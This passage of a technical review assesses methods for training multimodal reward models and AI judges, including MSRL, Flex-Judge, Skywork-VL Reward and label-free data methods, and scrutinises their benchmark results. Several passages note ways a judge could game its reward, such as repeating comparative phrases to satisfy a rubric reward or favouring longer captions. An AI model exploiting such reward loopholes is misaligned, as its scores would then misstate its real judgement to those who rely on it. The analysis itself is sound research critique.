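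In the paper's tests on VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 43.4% on hallucination, from 48.2% to 62.9% on reasoning, and from 37.7% to 46.1% on general prompts. On GenAI-Bench, the average rose from 36.1% to 45.2%. A version that gave its verdict before its reasoning scored 39.3% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 48.6% for the normal version.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting score. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Chris and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same untrained model scored 42.0% on hallucination, 63.0% on reasoning and 43.4% on general prompts. Flex-Judge scores barely higher. The two groups may have used different prompts or versions of the test, but the starting score in *Flex-Judge* could be low partly because the model struggled with the required format. If so, some of the improvement came from learning to give a usable verdict.

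Flex-Judge also made fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Park and colleagues' tests with inserted visual errors, which is further evidence of a real gain.

Ko and colleagues also found that adding more text training examples improved the judge on text benchmarks but made it worse on two image benchmarks. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. The result suggests caution about training on a million text pairs, though it comes from supervised training on one type of rationale. The OLMo 2 model in *BaseReward* still scored 85.6% on visual question answering after training on 378,000 text pairs.

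Developers often freeze the vision encoder to protect a model's visual skills. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues freeze both the encoder and the projector during reinforcement learning on text pairs. Freezing keeps the image features intact, but the language layers can still lose some of their ability to use them.

The *Flex-Judge* paper also claims that the quality of the data matters more than whether it includes images. The evidence is a version trained on 1,000 image examples, which scored 43.8% on VL-RewardBench against 48.6% for the text version. But Flex-Judge itself generated the rationales for the image examples, without the check against GPT-4o's ratings. The test therefore compares carefully filtered text with less carefully filtered image data, and can't show how the two would compare if both were good.

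### Images first, then text

Skywork-VL Reward reverses RoVRM's training order. This scalar model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained first on image pairs, then on a mixture of image and text pairs at a tenth of the learning rate. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. About 70% of the 190,000 pairs include images. The pairs come from public datasets and from some 50,000 human-labelled in-house comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems.

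The aim of the second stage was to improve the model's judgement of text, and the finished model did well there. It averaged 90.1% on RewardBench, compared with 82.1% for the untrained model and 93.1% for the best text-only reward models in the comparison. On VL-RewardBench, the effect of training varied sharply by category:

| Category | Untrained model | Skywork-VL Reward |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 43.4% | 66.0% |
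| Hallucination | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The 38-point gain on hallucination is consistent with the *BaseReward* results, where only models trained on image pairs scored well in this category. The training data includes RLAIF-V, which may again give the model an advantage on this test. Reasoning did not improve, despite the in-house comparisons. Wang and colleagues do not report results after the first stage alone, so it is unclear how much the text pairs added or whether they reduced the model's visual accuracy.

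### Where the transfer argument fails

Text-only preference data is mostly enough to teach a reward model to penalise rude answers and wrong sums. Text-trained judges came within a few points of image-trained ones on mathematics, and the best of them did well on safety. Gains on general prompts and visual question answering suggest that the language layers still apply what they learned from text reasonably well when an image is present. This transfer is weaker when a developer trains on too much text or chooses a collection that rewards the wrong qualities.

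The argument fails for the blue car because it assumes too readily that existing visual ability will supply the facts when a judge has to find a false detail in a fluent answer. Poor perception explains only some of these errors. In 60% of the cases that Flex-Judge judged wrongly in tests by Park and colleagues, it could identify the relevant detail when asked about it directly, but had not used it in its judgment.

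This would also explain why text-trained judges do well on visual question answering. A question such as "What colour is the car?" identifies the detail to check, and the two short answers differ on that detail. A long description may contain twenty claims, with nothing to indicate which one is false. Training on text pairs gives a judge little practice at checking such claims against a picture.

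With 5,000 image pairs, RoVRM matched a model trained on 83,000, which suggests that this habit takes relatively few image pairs to learn. The experiment used an older model and AI-made labels, so the number may not hold for current judges. If the pattern does hold, developers with a small labelling budget should spend it on pairs of answers that read equally well but differ in a visual fact, and use text-only data to teach manners and arithmetic.

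## Reinforcement learning in stages, from text to captions to images

RoVRM trained a scalar reward model on text, then on captions, then on images. In *MSRL* (multi-stage reinforcement learning), Wang and colleagues followed the same order with a judge that writes rationales, and they used far more text. They trained the judge on 400,000 text pairs, then on fewer than 40,000 pairs that involve images or video. If a judge can learn most of what it needs from text, developers can keep improving judges without paying for more image labels.

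The method, published in March 2026, has five steps:

| Step | Data | What the judge receives | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 40,000 HelpSteer3 examples with rationales | Text | Supervised, three passes |
| Text practice | 400,000 pairs from GRAM-R² | Text | GRPO |
| Caption practice | 19,442 multimodal pairs, plus some earlier text pairs | Captions in place of images and video | GRPO |
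| Distillation | Rationales from the caption-trained judge | Images and video | Supervised |
| Image practice | 20,038 multimodal pairs | Images and video | GRPO |

Every version starts from InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model. RoVRM's developers had chosen text pairs that suited the image task, but this time they drew the 400,000 pairs at random from GRAM-R², whose labels come partly from AI models. The vision encoder and projector stay frozen during the text steps. With eight outputs per pair and one pass over each dataset, the judge writes 3.2 million rationales on text pairs, about nine-tenths of its total during reinforcement learning.

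### One pair through the five steps

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a kayaker and a question about what the kayaker is wearing. The right answer is "yellow" and the wrong one is "black formal suit". A judge could reject the wrong answer without seeing the photograph, since few people kayak in a formal suit. If the answers were instead "a yellow raincoat" and "a red raincoat", the judge would need the photograph to choose between them.

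The first two steps don't use this pair. During the cold start, the judge imitates rationales about ordinary text answers and learns where to put its reasoning and its verdict. During text practice, it might compare a detailed explanation of why exercise helps mental health with one that just says "Exercise is good." This teaches it to prefer informative answers but doesn't help with the raincoats.

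In the caption stage, GPT-5 describes the photograph in words, such as "a man in a yellow raincoat kayaking on rough water". The judge reads this caption instead of looking at the image, so it can find the mistake by comparing two pieces of text. Before reasoning, it must also name the type of task, in this case image understanding. A correct name adds 0.2 to the usual rewards for format and accuracy, so a fully correct output receives 2.2. The developers also mix in one text pair from the earlier stage for every five caption pairs, so that the judge does not forget what it learned from text.

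The 0.2 bonus for naming the task can matter as much as the verdict, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. If all eight outputs choose A and one misnames the task, seven receive 2.2 and one receives 2.0. The advantages are then +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if that output had given the wrong verdict. The bonus's small size limits its influence only when the verdicts also differ. The bonus probably has little effect in practice, because Wang and colleagues use a different prompt for each of the four tasks and each prompt describes its task, so the judge should learn to name the task almost at once.

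At this point the judge can check an answer against a description, but it has not practised doing so with a photograph. Distillation is intended to teach that. The caption-trained judge acts as a teacher and writes several rationales for the pair. If seven choose A and one chooses B, the developers discard the one for B, along with any that break the format. From the rest they keep the rationale with the highest confidence. They then train the judge to minimise

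loss = −log P(c, o* | s)

where s is the pair with its photograph, c is GPT-5's caption, and o* is the selected rationale. The judge therefore learns to look at the photograph, write a caption like GPT-5's, and then reason from it.

The captioned pairs already have labels, but training here uses the teacher's majority verdict instead. When most of the teacher's verdicts are wrong, the judge learns to argue fluently for the wrong answer. UnifiedReward-Think avoided this by keeping only rationales that ended in the correct verdict.

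In the last step, the judge trains on the photographs themselves, and the vision encoder and projector can change too. Each output begins with the judge's own caption. If six of the eight outputs describe a yellow raincoat and choose A, while two describe a red one and choose B, GRPO makes the correct colour more likely in the caption and the wrong one less likely. A preference label can improve the judge's perception in this way only if the perceptual mistake changes the verdict.

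### Two pictures with the same caption

The caption works for the kayaker because the answer depends on a fact that fits in a sentence. Preferences between generated images often depend on details that a caption leaves out. Suppose the prompt is for a lighthouse on a cliff at sunset, and GPT-5 describes both candidates as "a white lighthouse on a rocky cliff under an orange sky". People prefer image A, where the light falls naturally across the rocks, to image B, where the tower leans slightly and the colours look flat. In caption practice, the judge receives the same description for both images, so it has no basis for choosing A.

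No judge can do better than chance on this pair, and any rationale for choosing one side must rely on a made-up difference, so training on such pairs is mostly wasted.

Small differences between the captions could do more harm. GPT-5 might use phrases such as "dramatic light" for attractive pictures, or describe detailed ones at greater length. The judge could then learn to favour such phrases or longer captions. In the final step the judge writes both captions itself, so it might prefer whichever picture it described more richly.

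Distillation also causes a problem when two captions are identical. The teacher's majority verdict is then arbitrary, but the judge still learns to give that verdict for the real pictures. Using the stored label instead would prevent this.

More than half of the caption data is at risk, since 10,119 of the 19,442 pairs compare generated images or videos. It is unknown how many of those preferences depend on beauty. The judge can still learn about appearance in the final step, which includes 9,695 pairs with the generated images or videos themselves.

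One of the developers' examples suggests that the finished judge keeps some habits from its text training. The judge compares two pictures of a monk leading a lost soul past broken statues. It criticises image A for being too sombre but praises image B for its "eerie, somber atmosphere". It adds that image B could improve by "mentioning the otherworldly hues", as if the picture were a piece of writing.

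Training on captions is likely to improve a judge's ability to identify what an image shows more than its ability to predict which image people prefer. Su and colleagues found that existing judges of generated images tend to be worse at one of these skills when they are better at the other.

### Results at two model sizes

The main baseline is a generative judge of the same size, trained on multimodal pairs with ordinary supervised learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fifth row gives the average over the three VL-RewardBench categories, weighted by their number of pairs.

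| Test | 4B baseline | 4B MSRL | 8B baseline | 8B MSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general prompts | 56.6 | 62.4 | 57.2 | 75.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 65.4 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 59.4 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| VL-RewardBench, recalculated overall | 62.6 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, mean of four columns | 69.3 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
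| GenAI-Bench, images | 62.3 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| ShareGPTVideo, answers about video | 70.4 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 75.9 | 80.6 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.6 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

MSRL scores higher in every row, which is good evidence that the full recipe makes a better judge than supervised training on multimodal pairs. Macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rises by about nine points at both model sizes, but the largest gains are in different categories. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 18.2 points on general prompts and only 3.7 on hallucination. There are 183 general prompts, so about 33 more correct verdicts account for almost two thirds of the macro gain. At 4 billion parameters, the largest gain is on hallucination, at 15.1 points, or about 113 more pairs judged correctly.

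When every pair counts equally, the smaller model gains almost 12 points and the larger one about 6. The two models' gains are similar on Multimodal RewardBench (4.6 and 4.3 points), as are their average gains on the image generation and video tests (6.4 points for both). For these two sizes, the paper's tables don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that larger models benefit more from text practice, which they base on a graph of models from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

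The smaller judge also ends up slightly better than the larger one at detecting hallucinations, by 80.5% to 78.2%. Text training is an unlikely explanation, because text pairs barely improved the ability of the scalar models in *BaseReward* to detect false claims. Captions, distillation or the final image pairs probably explain most of it. But the developers tested removing each stage only on the 8-billion-parameter model, where hallucination detection barely improved.

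On Multimodal RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, which accounts for three of the 4.3 points it gained overall. The safety category includes the questions about social bias, which are a poor measure of judgement. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that two reward models trained with the same method scored 99.8% and 18.7% on these questions, mainly because one favoured longer answers and the other shorter ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's score in the category that combines general prompts with reasoning fell from 65.7% to 64.2%.

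For generated images, MSRL's advantage is smaller than 5.5 points when measured against the better baseline. A scalar model trained on the same multimodal pairs reached 72.3% at 8 billion parameters and 69.0% at 4 billion, so MSRL leads it by 3.4 and 1.4 points. MSRL's largest video gain, 13.1 points on GenAI-Bench, is due in large part to a weak baseline. The 8-billion baseline scored 68.3%, well below the 4-billion baseline's 75.9%, while the two MSRL judges differ by less than a point. For answers about video, the training and test pairs both come from ShareGPTVideo, so that result is little evidence of how the judge would handle a new source.

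R1-Reward is a useful comparison because it was trained on about 200,000 image and video pairs and no text-only pairs. MSRL's 8-billion-parameter judge leads it by 4.5 points on macro accuracy (75.9% to 71.4%), but R1-Reward is slightly ahead when every pair counts equally (77.2% to 76.8%). On Multimodal RewardBench the two are almost level, at 80.5% and 80.0%. MSRL used at most 39,480 multimodal labels, about a fifth as many as R1-Reward, but it also started from a newer model, so training on text may not fully explain why it needed fewer labels.

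Large commercial models remain stronger on some tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, more than ten points above MSRL, but MSRL had higher macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench, with 75.9% to Gemini's 73.4%. Taking the majority of 16 verdicts raised MSRL's scores on these two tests to 81.3% and 77.5%.

The size of the headline gain is also uncertain because two versions of the paper differ. In the abstract for the June 2026 conference proceedings, Wang and colleagues report a rise from 68.5% to 74.8% on VL-RewardBench, a gain of 6.3 points compared with 9.3 in the March version. On GenAI-Bench they report a rise from 69.2% to 75.4%, a slightly larger gain than in March.

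### What the comparisons isolate

The 66.6% baseline used no reinforcement learning, wrote no rationales because its training pairs had none, and made only one pass over the data. The 9.3-point difference therefore combines the effects of text, captions, reinforcement learning, written reasoning and much more computation. To isolate the effect of text, the developers would need to give a judge the same cold start and then apply reinforcement learning using only the multimodal pairs.

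UnifiedReward-Think is the closest published substitute, because it used reinforcement learning on multimodal pairs without a text stage. It scored 72.2% in the MSRL comparison, 3.7 points below MSRL. On general prompts it scored higher than MSRL, 77.9% to 75.4%, so a model can also learn that category from image preferences. But it had a different starting model and different training data, so the 3.7-point gap is only a rough guide to what text adds.

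The developers also removed parts of the recipe one at a time from the 8-billion model. The figures are again percentages on VL-RewardBench.

| Version | General prompts | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the cold start and text practice | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without caption practice | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
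| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without image practice | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The four losses in macro accuracy from removing individual steps add up to 14.5 points, more than the total gain of 9.3. The steps evidently depend on one another, so the loss from removing a step does not measure its share of the gain. Chance also affects the losses, since each macro score has a margin of error of about three points. The losses from removing caption practice (1.6 points) or distillation (2.5 points) are too small to establish that either step helps.

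Removing the first stage lowers performance by 7.1 points (6.9 in the paper's text). General prompts account for about 60% of that loss.

However, this version of the judge lacked both the 400,000 text pairs and the cold start. Ko and colleagues had improved a judge with supervised training on only 1,000 text rationales, and MSRL's cold start has 40 times as many. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore come from learning to write a usable rationale, which wouldn't require large-scale text practice. Testing a version with the cold start but without the 400,000 pairs would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the case for scaling up text practice rests mainly on graphs of accuracy against the amount of text.

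The version without image practice still scores 72.6%, six points above the baseline. Wang and colleagues infer that the judge acquires most of its reasoning ability in the earlier stages. That may be right, but this judge was not trained on text alone. Caption practice uses 19,442 labels that people or AI models originally gave to images, videos or answers about them, and distillation then shows the judge real images. The developers plot accuracy during text practice, but their tables give no result for a judge that stopped there.

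The same version scores 74.6% on hallucination, compared with 74.5% for the baseline, which learned only from labelled multimodal pairs. Training on 400,000 text pairs, caption practice and distillation therefore gave the judge almost no advantage on this task. The final image practice then added 3.6 points. This difference is small, but it fits the *BaseReward* results.

### GPT-5's contribution

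Wang and colleagues accurately describe their gains as coming "without requiring additional multimodal preference annotations", but the method requires many captions. GPT-5 had to write about 29,600, one for each pair of answers and two for each pair of generated images or videos, unless some images appear more than once. Distillation then trains the judge to reproduce these captions. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning to describe images as GPT-5 does, rather than from transferring preferences. Training a judge on the captions without the text pairs' preference labels would show how large that part is.

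One experiment hints at how useful the captions are. Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5 captions and tested judges that had practised on different mixtures of caption pairs and text pairs:

| Caption pairs to text pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions only | 74.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 73.8% |
| 2 to 1 | 74.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 75.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 75.2% |

With GPT-5's captions and no images, the best of these judges reached 75.5%, about the same as the finished judge's 75.9% with images. A judge can therefore do well on this test without seeing the images if another model describes them. In the weight-merging experiments, however, text reward models given image descriptions still scored well below chance on hallucination. The difference could be due to better captions or to training in using them.

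The experiment was meant to show that mixing in text prevents forgetting. Captions alone did better than the 1-to-1 and 2-to-1 mixtures and only 0.9 points worse than the best mixture, which contradicts the developers' claim that using captions alone causes "clear degradation". With about 1,250 test pairs, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, so all the differences could be due to chance. The test also measures performance on captions, but a test of forgetting should measure performance on text.

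None of these experiments tests the finished judge without its images, which would show how much it relies on the wording of the answers. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of when multimodal reinforcement learning teaches a model to look at the image, includes counterfactual scenes for testing visual grounding. A similar test would be especially useful for MSRL's general prompts, where the gain was largest and training on text mattered most.

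### The run with 5,000 image pairs

The developers also repeated the final step with 5,000 multimodal pairs instead of 20,000. They show the result in a graph and call the improvement substantial. They conclude that image labels bring diminishing returns once a judge has practised enough on text.

Using 5,000 pairs in the final step cuts that step's labels by 75%, but it cuts the total number of multimodal labels by only 38%, from about 39,500 to 24,400, because both versions had already used 19,442 in caption form. The true totals may be lower, since both stages draw on the same sources and some pairs could appear in both. The full final step adds only 3.3 points to the 8-billion-parameter judge's score, so it is hard to measure on this test how much of that gain 5,000 pairs would preserve.

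Diminishing returns are still plausible, since RoVRM also needed few image pairs after its text training. But neither experiment shows that returns diminish equally for every skill. A judge might need few additional labels to learn which answer is more helpful, but many to learn which of two lighthouse images looks better.

### Work since March 2026

No independent replication of MSRL appears to have been published by early December 2026. Wang and colleagues have released training scripts for each step, but users must prepare the data files in the required format, supply the distilled rationales, and write their own benchmark adapters. This work involves several choices that could affect the scores.

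Two reward models from April 2026 took other approaches. *DT2IT-MRM* converts existing preferences between generated images into comparisons in which the judge receives both pictures in random order, with the original prompt and an instruction to evaluate them. This keeps the visual differences that a caption would lose, so the judge could learn from the two lighthouses. *You Only Judge Once* changes how a scalar model scores several responses. Its 4-billion-parameter model had the highest average across six multimodal benchmarks of the open models it was compared with, which included R1-Reward (66.5%) and Skywork-VL Reward (63.0%).

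## Preference labels made without human annotators

Even MSRL needed up to 39,500 labelled pairs involving images or video. Developers can get such labels without paying people to compare answers. They can have another model compare the answers, check the answers against a stored solution, use a program to deliberately make one answer worse, or use a model's votes on its own output.

Suppose a photograph shows a red fence, and one description calls it red while another calls it blue. Any of these methods could label that pair correctly. But the methods mislabel different pairs, and a judge trained on their labels can learn those mistakes too.

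### Asking another model

Early projects paid for labels from commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF-V* that open models could label preferences if the task was simpler. They sampled several descriptions of an image from one model, so that the candidates shared a style. A language model then split each description into separate claims, such as "the fence is red". The labelling model used the image to answer a yes-or-no question about each claim, and the description with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one.

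Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the claim-by-claim labels, compared with 66.7% when the same model gave each description one overall score and 92.3% for the labels in a GPT-4V dataset. These rates are slightly inflated because a pair also counted as correct when the evaluators thought its two descriptions equally good. A small model mentioned absent objects in 54.5% of its descriptions before training, 53.1% after training on labels from overall scores, and 20.6% after training on the claim-by-claim labels.

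Counting false claims doesn't measure what a description leaves out. "There are two horses" gets a perfect score, even if the person wanted to know about the fence. Yu and colleagues kept the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers within one word of each other, which prevents a general bias towards short answers, but their labels still contain no information about tone or usefulness.

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended model-made labels to video and audio. A stronger and a weaker model answer the same question, and two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, compare the answers. Each teacher scores both answers from 0 to 10, picks a winner and explains the choice under a fixed rubric covering fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. *Omni-RRM* discards the pair if the teachers pick different winners. Depending on the models, a teacher preferred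 the weaker model's answer in 2% to 32% of cases, so assuming that the stronger model always wins would have produced many wrong labels.

The result was 41,000 pairs, 17,000 of them about images. The judge first imitated the teachers' rationales and then trained with GRPO, which the researchers added mainly to improve its verdicts on close pairs. In 28% of the data, the teachers' scores for the two answers differ by less than two points. The reward is

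reward = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

where each part runs from −1 to 1. The preference part depends on the verdict and on how close the judge's scores are to the teachers'. The rubric part mostly checks that the judge wrote something under all five headings, with a small bonus for comparative words that support the verdict. A judge that wrote "A is better than B" five times would collect it in full.

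The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning only | 57.8 | 60.4 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, preference only | 57.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| ShareGPTVideo | 66.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Audio-HH-RLHF | 62.4 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| Mean | 61.0 | 63.7 | 71.8 |

GRPO accounted for three quarters of the average gain. That gain was 10.8 points, or 17.7% in relative terms, though the abstract calls the 17.7% "absolute". The researchers made the audio test by running written prompts through a speech synthesiser and keeping the original preference labels. The judge scored 69.8% on the text version of the same corpus, so the audio test probably measures its judgement of text more than its ability to process speech.

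Labels for video and audio did not make up for the lack of image labels. When Kong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version without the image pairs, it scored 53.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 58.5% when trained on the full mixture and 53.7% before any training.

The finished judge did better on video than its two teachers, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao, which scored 53.9% (close to guessing) and 77.0% on ShareGPTVideo. Discarding the pairs on which the teachers disagreed could explain this. If the teachers made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 52% of pairs and be right about 80% of those. But the researchers discarded only 19% of the video pairs, so the teachers must have agreed far more often. Either the training pairs were easier than the test, or the teachers often made the same mistakes, which a check for agreement can't catch.

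Four human annotators reviewed 300 of the labels, and a majority agreed with 83% of them. The sample contained about as many close pairs as easy ones, so the error rate in the full dataset may be lower than 17%. That rate is still probably too high to ignore, particularly if the errors follow a pattern.

### Using a stored answer

A judge can also learn from questions whose answers are already known. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many ways of continuing a partly finished solution. The search produced short and long solutions to each problem, some with the right final answer and some with a wrong one. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones in all four combinations of length, so that a judge can't do well by always choosing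 the longer text.

Models that label data seem to favour long explanations, even wrong ones. Chen and colleagues had judge models choose between a bare correct answer and a long, wrong explanation. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 4.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. The test is harsh because it uses problems that none of the sampled models had solved, so the judges may have been unable to tell which answer was right. But a teacher model labelling problems beyond its ability is in the same position, and these results suggest that it would usually prefer the long explanation.

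The search produced 13,000 pairs, which the researchers added to 142,000 from public datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of judges based on Qwen3-VL-8B. M-JudgeBench is the researchers' own test.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench, without safety | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Public pairs | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| Public and search pairs, supervised | 76.8 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
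| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of both | 80.8 | 65.5 | 62.4 |

In supervised training, the search pairs helped only on M-JudgeBench, which closely resembles them because it also pairs correct and incorrect solutions of different lengths. Reinforcement learning raised the VL-RewardBench score as well, but the researchers did not run it without the search pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed. Neither the search pairs nor reinforcement learning changed the score on Multimodal RewardBench.

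Labelling by the final answer also means that a solution that misreads the image but reaches the right number by luck counts as the better one. The method works only for questions with a definite answer, which excludes most requests to describe a photograph.

### Changing one word

The approach that needs the least compute starts with a caption that is probably true and makes it false. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses a simple program to edit captions from the web, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one, and labels the original as the better caption. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

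The reward model is just as simple. A vision-language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers. The researchers freeze the whole model, read the numbers from a layer below the top, and train only a linear head, which is one weight for each number:

score = w · (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

Here hₜ is the list for token t of the response, T is the number of tokens, and w is the list of weights. The smallest version trains 2,048 weights. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss but compares every original caption in a batch of eight with every edited one, which gives 64 comparisons instead of eight.

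Editing one word keeps the author, length and style the same across the pair, so only the factual difference can explain the label. Another head was trained with human captions as winners and a model's captions of the same images as losers. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and selected captions with more hallucinations than random choice did, apparently because it had learned to recognise human writing.

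Captions from other images make poor losers for a different reason. Suppose that each caption has a topic, such as horses, and is either correct or incorrect, and that a share η of the original captions is correct for every topic. With losers from other images, the best possible score is

score = log [p(topic given the image) / p(topic)] + constant

Correctness does not appear in the formula, so an accurate and an inaccurate caption about horses get the same score. If the loser is instead an edited copy on the same topic, the best score for a correct caption exceeds that for an incorrect one by

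log [η / (1 − η)]

With 90% of captions correct, the gap is 2.2. The argument assumes that editing an incorrect caption makes it correct, which is optimistic. If the original caption calls a red fence green, changing "green" to "blue" produces a second incorrect caption.

The actual pairs vary more than the fence example suggests. About two thirds swap words and keep the length fixed. Others shuffle sentences, attach the end of another caption, or use another image's caption. Overall, the losing captions are about 5% shorter. Making both captions in a pair the same length doesn't completely remove the effect of length on the score, because most of the 64 comparisons involve captions of different images.

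### How good the edited captions are as training data

With a frozen model of 32 billion parameters, the head scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. All of that lead comes from the hallucination category, where it scored 81.0% to GPT-4o's 67.6%. It was slightly behind on general prompts (47.5% to 49.1%) and further behind on reasoning (66.3% to 70.5%). On macro accuracy, which weights the three categories equally, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points. These results would be expected if a model learns mainly to notice a wrong colour or number from the training pairs.

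The head and GPT-4o scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench and its successor, MMRB2. The frozen model is a more demanding comparison, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. When prompted to judge the MMRB2 pairs directly, the frozen model scored 64.6%, against 59.9% for the head. The head is much faster because it writes no text, but on MMRB2 it made less effective use of the information already in the model.

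Training used no preference labels, but the researchers used a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to pick the best layer for each model size. At 4 billion parameters, the chosen layer beat the top layer by 5.8 points on the five categories they consider trainable. Several neighbouring layers worked about equally well, so a small labelled set might have been enough to choose one, but the method as published still depends on human judgements.

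Another comparison used 15,000 edited pairs and 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. When only a tiny head was trained on a frozen model, the edited pairs scored 3 to 4 points higher on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench. Training the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%, compared with 57% to 58% for the head trained on edited pairs. Edited captions are therefore better for training a tiny head, but not necessarily in general.

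This comparison also showed that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 public pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training set, which is a problem for other work too. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models not trained on that data scored 60% to 64%.

The choice of edits changes what the head learns, even when the benchmark score barely changes. The researchers ranked the edits by how much they lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on edits that CLIP detected and another on edits that it missed. The two heads scored about the same on the trainable categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the head trained on missed edits did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) but worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

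Visibility may not have caused the difference. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of all pairs, the edit falls after that limit, and all the undetected edits are in that group. The two heads may therefore differ because one was trained on edits near the start of a caption and the other on edits near the end.

### Choosing among real answers

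An edited caption is an artificial mistake. To see whether the heads could recognise natural ones, the researchers sampled 16 captions for each photograph and let a head choose. They measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that was not in the image, using a metric called CHAIR. These are averages over two sets of prompts and two sizes of captioning model:

| Caption chosen | Share that mentions an absent object |
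|---|---|
| The captioning model's default output | 37.1% |
| Choice of the 8-billion-parameter head trained on edits | 39.7% |
| Choice of a head retrained on the model's own mistakes | 32.1% |
| Best of the 16 every time | 7.7% |

The head trained on edits gave no benefit here. In another test, it almost always ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error, but this ability did not help it pick the most truthful of 16 different captions.

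On questions with definite answers, results depended on which model produced the answers. On two standard tests, taking the majority answer beat using the head trained on edited captions by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On 500 harder questions, where the larger model was often confidently wrong, the majority answer was right 66.8% of the time and the smallest head's choice 77.6%. But picking the answer that a 2-billion-parameter model without this training gave the highest probability reached 76.0%, so the training added little or nothing.

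To retrain the head, the researchers replaced the artificial errors with mistakes from the models' own answers. A program compared captions with the objects recorded for each photograph and checked other answers against stored solutions. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions with definite answers. The retrained head lowered caption hallucination by 5.1 points. When the researchers left one set of caption prompts out of training, hallucination on that set still fell by 4.1 points.

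CHAIR provided both the training labels for captions and the final measurement, so the result shows only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects of the kinds CHAIR tracks. CHAIR would not count other errors, such as a wrong fence colour. It is also unknown whether the captions became less informative.

The retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Its score on the reasoning part of MMRB2 rose slightly in the paper's tables, from 53.3% to 53.9%, although the abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, a head trained first on edits and then on checked mistakes improved from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench. Better selection evidently doesn't always require a lower benchmark score.

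The same idea worked for generated images, though the evidence was weaker. An object detector checked whether each picture contained the right objects in the right number, colour and position. A head trained on the detector's labels chose a correct picture 5.4 points more often than random selection, with a margin of error of about five points. The head trained only on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random selection.

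Improving the choice among finished answers is easier than improving the model that writes them. Training the captioning model itself on preference pairs reduced hallucination from 44.6% to 41.4% with checked labels, 41.2% with random labels, and 39.0% with pairs chosen by a head. Most of the benefit evidently came from something other than correct labels.

### When a model labels its own data

Majority voting can label answers without a stronger model or a stored answer. It treats the model's most common answer as correct, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a photograph contains three horses, one of them almost hidden, and a model counts two in 60% of its attempts. If six of eight sampled answers say "two" and the rest correctly say "three", GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of −1.73.

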